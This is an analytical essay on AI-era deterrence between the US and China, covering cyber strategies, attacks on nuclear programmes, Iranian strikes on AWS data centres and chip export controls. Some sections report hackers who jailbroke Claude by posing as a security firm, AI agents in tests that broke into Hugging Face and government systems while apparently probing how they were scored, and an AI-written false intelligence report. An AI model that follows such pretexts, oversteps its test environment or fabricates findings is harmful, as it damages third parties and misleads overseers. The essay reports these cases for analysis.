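The White House made the latest American threat in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which promises to use every instrument of national power to raise the costs of aggression and to "impose consequences on those who do act against us". Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) reports that Trump released the seven-page plan on 6 March. He also signed an order telling the secretary of state to impose sanctions on countries that tolerate cybercrime.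 Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) reports that the plan commits the country to keep leading in the development of AI tools. The threat does not distinguish attacks that use AI from other attacks.

Deterrence has featured in American cyber strategies since 2003, though RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks it had little force until the first Trump administration. In *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, the Washington think tank CSIS welcomed the 2026 plan as an overdue warning to adversaries, and noted that it opens with a list of past successes in cyberspace followed by a threat. Evidence that a government has used its weapons before makes a threat more believable, but rivals learn little from a threat of unspecified consequences about which actions would trigger them.

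RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* describes the role of deterrence in the plan as still unclear. The title of the plan's first pillar, "shape adversary behaviour", implies that threats can change what rivals choose to do, but much of the text under it is about using force to find and defeat them. Since 2018 American military hackers have practised "persistent engagement", operating continually in foreign networks to disrupt attackers before they strike. This may well stop particular attacks, but it also raises *e* in the earlier formula, because other states can expect American hackers in their networks even if they hold back.

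NATO's threat is deliberately vague. At the 2014 Wales summit, its members declared that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, the promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. Britain has come closer to naming AI. Its Integrated Review of March 2021 restated a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the government reserved the right to reconsider if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made this necessary. Those technologies would presumably include an AI system that could kill on that scale.

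The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned about AI directly in June 2026, but they mostly talked about defence. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* quotes their joint statement as saying that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The agencies told organisations to patch software, replace old systems and limit access to critical ones, which is deterrence by denial at most.

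China's 2019 defence white paper repeats an old formula that China will not attack unless attacked, but will surely counterattack if attacked. The formula is broad enough to cover an AI-enabled attack or an attack on a Chinese AI laboratory, though it mentions neither. Chinese officials usually answer accusations of hacking with denials rather than threats.

The published threats over AI development come from private authors. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to make their escalation ladders known in advance, but no state has published one. A government may have made a threat privately, but outsiders could not judge whether it worked.

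### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a rival's AI project to keep it from advancing. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They found three conditions that made this more likely: the two states had fought before, their foreign policy interests diverged, and the target had a highly autocratic government.

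An American official could see all three in China. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and a country with a nuclear arsenal could retaliate far more severely. The United States decided against attacking China even before it had such an arsenal. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

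Fuhrmann and Kreps explain when states attack, not how much time the attacks buy. For that the best evidence comes from individual cases:

| Attack | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli air raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | No agreed figure | Began a secret weapons programme |
| Israeli air raid on a reactor at al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and did not rebuild |
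| Stuxnet computer worm, Iran, about 2009–2010 | From almost nothing to two years | Replaced damaged machines and enriched more uranium |
| American air strikes, Iran, June 2025 | From a few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with international inspectors |

Both sides of the argument cite Osirak. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it had started up, and Iraq never got plutonium from it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid, only scientists who were drifting toward one. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start a weapons programme in secret. It also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of producing plutonium, which was slower and technically harder. The programme was badly run, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a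 weapon, and it took the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to stop it.

Stuxnet is closer to the sabotage that supporters of MAIM have in mind. The worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the controllers of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while operators saw normal readings on their screens. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She pointed out that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks, and argued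 that the worm may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed.

Iran also invested in its own hackers. In 2012 a virus wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. They could not show that Stuxnet had prompted the attack, but Stuxnet had at least demonstrated what such weapons could do.

Estimates of delay are especially unreliable when they come from the attacker. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly put the setback at a few months, but the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. The United States and Israel were attacking Iran again by the end of February 2026.

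Israel's raid on al-Kibar in Syria shows that such attacks can succeed. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which spared the Syrian government the humiliation of admitting the loss and eased some of the pressure to retaliate. An attack on a large commercial data centre would be much harder to keep quiet. Syria also depended heavily on North Korean help and had few experts of its own, whereas a leading AI power has thousands of researchers who would still know how to do the work. In that respect it is more like Iraq and Iran, which rebuilt their nuclear programmes after they were attacked.

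### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres went from hypothetical to actual targets on 1 March 2026. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states in retaliation. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Shahed drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain the same morning. Amazon's account, in AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026), is almost the same, but attributes the damage in Bahrain to "a drone strike in close proximity".

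The drone damage shut the sites down. Amazon described structural damage and a disrupted power supply in a statement carried by Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain* reports that more than 109 services failed or slowed in the UAE region. Customers lost access to banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that Amazon warned of a "prolonged" recovery.

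Iran struck again later in March and on 1 April, both times in Bahrain. The April strike came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they would target American companies (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The Guards said they were targeting data centres that support "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations (News On AIR, 2026, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*).

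The claim has some basis. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American armed forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The armed forces did not disclose whether the strikes affected their operations. Nothing in the Guards' statement suggests that Iran wanted to slow AI development.

Amazon responded mainly by telling customers to move their work to other regions. There are no reports that the United States retaliated specifically for the strikes on the data centres. It was already bombing Iran, so a separate punishment would be hard to identify. Because the bombing had already begun, the strikes are also weak evidence of whether a state would attack a rival's data centre in peacetime. Iran had just lost its supreme leader and had much less to fear from further escalation than China would if it were considering an attack on an American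 laboratory.

Iran's drone strikes on AWS data centers are better evidence about vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues were worried about hypersonic missiles, but slow and fairly cheap drones were enough to disable data centers. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate sites with their own power, so that a fire or flood at one leaves the others running. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones at once. Accidents are very unlikely to do that, but an enemy can choose to hit several zones together.

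Shutting down a service is also different from setting back an AI project. A bank that has kept copies of its data can move its software to servers in another country within days, but a developer cannot so easily replace the chips it trains on. Amazon's customers in the Gulf were mostly using computing power for ordinary business, so the strikes there do not show how long losing training chips would delay a developer.

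### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of a state using frontier AI against others is an espionage campaign that Anthropic named GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tricked Claude by posing as a legitimate security firm running defensive tests. Claude then searched for weak points, wrote attack code and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

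The Express Tribune reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities, according to Firstpost. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic was making accusations without evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

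Some outsiders doubted the attribution too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* describes a critic who gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any proof of Chinese sponsorship. Claude's answer was no, which is weak evidence, but the critic's complaint is reasonable because Anthropic published its conclusion without the technical evidence others would need to check it.

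There is no public record of sanctions, indictments or any other penalty against China for GTG-1002. Members of Congress called on Anthropic's chief executive to testify, according to a report linked to by Aviatrix, a network security company. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attribution, so uncertainty about who was responsible cannot be the whole reason China went unpunished. The victims' governments may have been less confident, or may have regarded the campaign as ordinary spying, which states seldom punish severely because they all do it.

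The United States does punish some hackers. The National's *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals* (2026) reports that the Treasury imposed sanctions on Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace for Chinese-speaking criminals, on the same day in September 2026 that the FBI published a cyber strategy. A senior official called the strategy "a signal to our adversaries". A criminal marketplace can't retaliate with trade restrictions or missiles, so the sanctions are weak evidence of how the United States would treat a foreign ministry or army.

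Hostile use of AI continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a suspected Russian campaign against Ukrainian officials. The hackers built a system that rewrote their malware whenever security software detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions worked on software for suppressing air defences and added 12 targets in Taiwan to a simulation, according to The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

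In December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to run several stages of intrusions into American government bodies and critical infrastructure with little human help. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says officials increasingly suspected that China-linked hackers were behind recent attacks on an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Department of Agriculture. The government had not officially confirmed China's involvement. If the suspicion is right, the March strategy failed to deter these attacks, though it might have deterred worse ones.

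### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The people in charge of GTG-1002 could have weighed a threat against the value of the secrets, but in several incidents in 2026 nobody made such a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during internal tests. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch.

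In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

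Governments were also among the victims. In June an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The news broke in September, on the second day of Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision.

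Australia is an American ally, so its government had little reason to suspect that the United States was attacking its health service. A Chinese ministry that found an American agent in its servers could easily have concluded that the United States was attacking it. More than two months passed before the public learned of the Australian breach, but in a crisis a government might have only hours to decide whether a breach was an attack.

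Accidents weaken deterrence in two ways. Suppose a victim traces 100 intrusions to computers in a rival country, whose government ordered 90 of them. If the victim retaliates whenever it is at least 75 per cent sure that an intrusion was ordered, it will respond. But if runaway agents add 80 intrusions that look the same, the government ordered only 90 of 180, and the victim's confidence in any one case falls to 50 per cent. The victim then stops retaliating, and the rival's hackers can pass off their intrusions as accidents. If the victim retaliates anyway, half the punishment is for intrusions the rival did not order, so the rival gains less by restraining its hackers.

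A threat can still influence the people who run the agents. A government that expected to be punished for accidents would have a reason to make companies isolate their tests properly, much as the American order on cybercrime threatens states that tolerate criminals. Such a threat would discourage carelessness and make accidents rarer, but it would not stop one already under way. At that point, a quick and believable explanation would help most. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which they might use to send such an explanation.

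### The Chinese ship

Biddle's article is mainly about a different danger, that AI might mislead people who do have the authority to attack. It draws on a CNN investigation published ten days earlier, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The investigation described an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

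An analyst at US Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings in the standard format of an intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting. Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

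CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Accounts differ on how the chatbot got secret material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave it intercepted communications along with public information, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that the system combined public information with intercepts stored in government databases. If Ynet is right, the mistake came from a tool with official access to secrets, which would be more worrying than one analyst's misuse of a chatbot.

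The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, and that it is committed to rigorous verification. Other outlets repeated CNN's reporting without adding evidence. The story still depends on a few anonymous sources, though they agree on the main events.

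They probably do not justify the headline about a US–China war, let alone Biddle's remark that the episode could have led to human extinction. People caught the error in 2026 before anyone boarded the ship. Boarding a merchant ship would have been a serious provocation, but China would have had many possible responses short of fighting. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. American intelligence had made that mistake without using a chatbot. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic.

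AI sped up the mistake and made it look more polished. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said. The problem for deterrence is again a high *e*, because American forces might seize a Chinese ship over cargo it isn't carrying.

An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the same Special Operations Command, was concerned about malign actors. A month before the CNN story, he warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Forged evidence can make an innocent state look guilty, and officials who know that forgeries are common may also dismiss real evidence of a state's guilt.

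### Why successes are hard to see

Nearly all of these cases are failures or accidents, partly because successful deterrence is harder to observe. A drone strike does visible damage, but when a general cancels an operation because of a threat, the only evidence, if any, is a secret memo. A list of known attacks will therefore make deterrence look less effective than it is.

Scholars have the same trouble with conventional war, where the records are much better. In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett assembled several dozen crises in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, and counted the successes and failures. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined the cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and rejected most of them. In many, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack or that the supposed defender had tried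 to deter it.

The closest thing to a success in cyberspace is similarly ambiguous. In 2015, after the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions, Xi agreed that China would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The threat of sanctions may have contributed, but so may the American indictments of Chinese military officers in 2014 and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Some of the apparent fall may also be due to hackers getting better at hiding.

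Attackers' own accounts are weak evidence of why they hold back. Handala, a hacking group that experts link to Iran, claimed in June 2026 to have breached the California Water Service and emphasized its own restraint, according to The National. Its members may have feared US retaliation if they caused serious harm. They may just as well have been unable to do more and presented that as restraint.

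A quiet period is also weak evidence that threats work. Suppose there would be a 20 per cent chance each year of a devastating AI-enabled attack on the United States without threats. Three years would then pass without an attack about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Even if threats had made such an attack impossible, three quiet years would be only about twice as likely as they would be without threats.

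## Whether export controls have discouraged rivals

Export controls leave a clearer record than threats of attack, because chips are physical goods and companies report what they sell. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. People debating whether this policy works often merge two questions. One is whether it reduced what China could build (denial of inputs), and the other is whether it changed what China chose to attempt (dissuasion).

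American statements about the purpose of export controls mostly describe denial. CNAS (2025) wanted to keep China from getting computing power that could give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said its newest rule would stop companies from getting around the older ones. Neither mentions persuading China to give up competing. But in its 2005 strategy, the Pentagon expected a sustained American lead to discourage competitors, so the controls might dissuade China even if nobody designed them to.

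### The rules and their reversals

Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* between them list most of the main steps:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tightened the performance tests and covered Chinese-owned companies abroad |
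| December 2024 | Blacklisted many more Chinese firms and restricted more tools |
| January 2025 | Extended licensing to the whole world, a rule that the next administration never enforced |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Began to license Nvidia's stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries |

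The main performance test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China.

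The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under a new lower threshold of 2,400. The H20 was weak for training but useful for inference (running a model that is already trained). The April 2025 ban blocked its sale to China, and *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration allowed sales again three months later.

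The H200 decision, which President Trump announced in December 2025 after meeting Xi Jinping, was a bigger reversal. Under the January rule, exporters could apply to ship chips that scored below 21,000, with a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores the same as the H100 and nearly seven times as high as the chip the government had banned nine months earlier. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government took a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through.

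By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military (Huamani and Rugaber, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Nvidia's top lawyer testified that Alibaba and ByteDance had commented on the draft conditions, according to a congressional summary reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted their edits.

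Then the Chinese government held the chips back. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August China began admitting some chips case by case, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of this generation of chips in the quarter to 25 October, but it stopped shipping them and did not say why.

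From the start, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in Singapore or Malaysia. The November rule deals with this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

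The restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that computing services fell outside its rules, and had backed a bill to give it the power to regulate them. A data centre operator might argue in court that the agency still lacks that power.

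### How much computing power China lost

No government publishes a count of China's AI chips, so researchers have to estimate it. They usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. This leaves out differences in memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* groups sales of the leading chips by buyer. To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, then allowed for undetected shipments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares two countries' customs records. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, one writer estimated China's total by adding up supply, including rented foreign capacity, and another by working out how much computing China's AI services would need. For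 Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study of company roadmaps, and David Feith, a former Trump administration official, cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Epoch AI |
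| Chips smuggled through Malaysia, 2024–25 | More than $3 billion | Epoch AI |
| China's total computing power, from supply | 2.7 million H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk |
| China's total computing power, from demand | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's output in 2026 compared with Nvidia's | 4% | Anthropic |
| Huawei's output in 2026 compared with American production | 1 to 2% | Feith |

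The smuggling estimate is the most important of these and the least certain. Epoch AI found direct evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, about a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made at home, which implies a legitimate stock of around 1.2 million. Smuggling would then account for a fifth of all Chinese computing power at the estimate's low end and more than half at its high end. Adding the median estimate to China's legal holdings raises its share of the world's computing power from about 5 per cent to about 8.

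The Malaysian figure comes from a mismatch in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with the court cases. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, attribute the smuggling partly to the superior performance and greater supply of American chips.

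The two ChinaTalk totals are close, and the writers did not compare notes until they had finished. The agreement may still be luck, because the demand estimate relied heavily on guesswork, by its author's account.

On these figures, the controls have denied China a large amount of computing power. Its share of the world's total is small and has been falling, and its own factories cannot make up the shortfall. Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Chinese manufacturers also lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

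A falling share does not measure the effect of the controls, however, because American companies were buying chips so fast that China's share could have fallen without any restrictions. The licence applications are a better clue to what China would have bought. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, nearly twice the stock that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. Companies may inflate requests that they expect a government to cut, but there was clearly a lot of unmet demand.

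China's shortage in late 2026 was only partly due to American policy, because China's own government also kept chips out. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

### Whether China changed its plans

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and published its *Made in China 2025* industrial plan in 2015. In 2017 it announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The chip fund's first round raised about 139 billion yuan, and its second, in 2019, raised about 204 billion. A third round in May 2024 raised 344 billion, roughly as much as the first two together.

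China's spending shows no sign that the controls discouraged it. It is harder to say whether they encouraged it. Anthropic points out that China's big programmes predate the controls, so the controls did not start the effort. The fund's third round might have been smaller without them, but the fund was already growing.

The earlier test for dissuasion, in which a rival builds when *qV* > *K*, helps explain why chip controls could backfire. Suppose a domestic chip industry would cost China 30 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If China can buy all the American chips it wants, its own industry might be worth only 40, and the expected value of 20 is less than the cost. If the United States cuts off the supply, the industry might be worth 100, and the expected value of 50 is more than the cost. Controls on chips alone would then have led China to build a competing industry. Controls on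 chipmaking tools have the opposite effect because they lower *q*. If they cut the chance of success to 25 per cent, the expected value falls to 25, which is below the cost again.

China went ahead anyway, which suggests that it values an independent supply very highly or rates its engineers' chances of success higher than Americans do. There is some evidence for the second explanation. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes renewed optimism among Chinese leaders in early 2025. That February, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that his earlier worries about the lack of advanced Chinese chips had eased. However, Ren had a strong incentive to say this because Huawei depends on state support.

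According to Anthropic, the heads of China's AI laboratories name the shortage of computing power as a chief obstacle and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of obtaining American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

These complaints have not led the companies to abandon frontier AI. The clearest example of a cancelled plan is Alibaba's proposal to split off its cloud business, which it dropped in November 2023, blaming the chip restrictions. But that plan concerned corporate structure, and Alibaba went on building models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Alibaba and ByteDance moved the training of their flagship models to data centres in Southeast Asia, according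 to another Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

The Chinese government's behaviour changed more. By 2026 it was turning away chips that Chinese companies wanted. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even as demand for computing power grew. The controls may therefore have discouraged China from relying on American chips, which is close to the opposite of discouraging it from building advanced AI.

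The reversals in American policy gave the Chinese government good reason to build its own chip factories, since permission to buy American chips might end within three months, though companies had reason to wait out a ban that might be just as brief. The controls also lacked the promise that Schelling thought every threat needs. The United States never said that it would lift them if Chinese laboratories stopped short of some dangerous capability, so restraint in AI would not have restored access to the chips. Trade bargaining did more to loosen the rules than China's conduct in AI.

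### Controls that leak, or controls that backfire

Anthropic argues that the controls work but that Chinese laboratories partly get around them. These laboratories have enough talent to match American ones, it says, and lack only computing power. They have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Better algorithms cannot make up for the lack of computing power for long, because discovering them takes a great many experiments, which also need chips. If the United States stopped these workarounds, it might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028.

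Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It competes with cheaper Chinese models and would gain if their developers had fewer chips and could not learn from Claude. The paper also presents the 12 to 24 months only as a possibility and does not derive the figure. After four years of controls, the measured lag between Chinese and American models was still well short of a year. The paper's explanation is plausible, given the evidence of smuggling, but it is hard to refute because its defenders can credit the controls if China falls behind and blame leaks if it keeps up.

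Paul Triolo, who wrote the Cairo Review essay in mid-2025, advises companies on Chinese technology policy, so he has clients with a stake in the trade. He thinks the controls were a mistake from the beginning. In his account, researchers who worried about anyone misusing AI proposed controlling computing power, and officials in Washington then used the idea against China alone. He says the policy disrupted chip companies across allied countries, cost them hundreds of billions of dollars, and left them less to spend on research. He argues that it also pushed Huawei to rebuild the entire Chinese supply chain, provoked China into restricting mineral exports, and made agreement on AI safety less likely, since China has to be part of any such agreement.

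Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling chips, makes a narrower version of the case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that restrictions shut American firms out of the world's second-largest economy and encourage Huawei to develop alternatives, according to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening*. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports.

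The evidence since Triolo wrote only partly supports his side. James reports that Chinese chips now dominate the Chinese market, as Triolo and Huang expected. But Huawei is estimated to make only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, so it cannot meet that market's demand. The harm to American companies is also hard to find in late 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. The harm would return if demand elsewhere weakened.

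Triolo's claim that the leading Chinese AI companies have little or no connection to the armed forces also looks weak. The Pentagon lists several of them as military-linked, though a listing is only an accusation. Anthropic says that the Chinese military buys DeepSeek's models for coordinating drone swarms. Reuters found that a blacklisted university with close military ties had bought H200s in October 2026. Triolo is more convincing when he warns that China's leaders might act against Taiwan, when they otherwise would not have, if they believed that American laboratories were close to AGI using chips made there. China would then be the declining state in Powell's model, partly because of the controls.

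### Why the record cannot settle it

The ideal test would compare China as it is with a China that had been free to buy chips since 2022. Anthropic would be right about the value of controls if the unrestricted China had much better models, and Triolo and Nvidia would be right about substitution if it had much weaker chipmakers. Both could easily be true, because controls can hold back a country's models this year and strengthen its chip industry ten years from now. CSIS takes a similar middle position, that the controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

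Comparing China before and after October 2022 makes it hard to isolate the effect of US export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, and governments and companies everywhere began spending far more on AI. The earlier period is also a poor baseline because the United States had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2019 and 2020, so Chinese leaders had learned the risk of depending on foreign suppliers two years before the AI controls began.

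The reversals of US export controls are weak evidence on whether controls drive China to substitute its own chips. If they do, relaxing them should slow substitution, and China should have welcomed H200 chips, but it refused most of them. China may want self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, or earlier bans may have taught it never to depend on American chips again. The refusal is consistent with both explanations. The H20 ban lasted only three months, which is too short to affect a chip factory that takes years to build.

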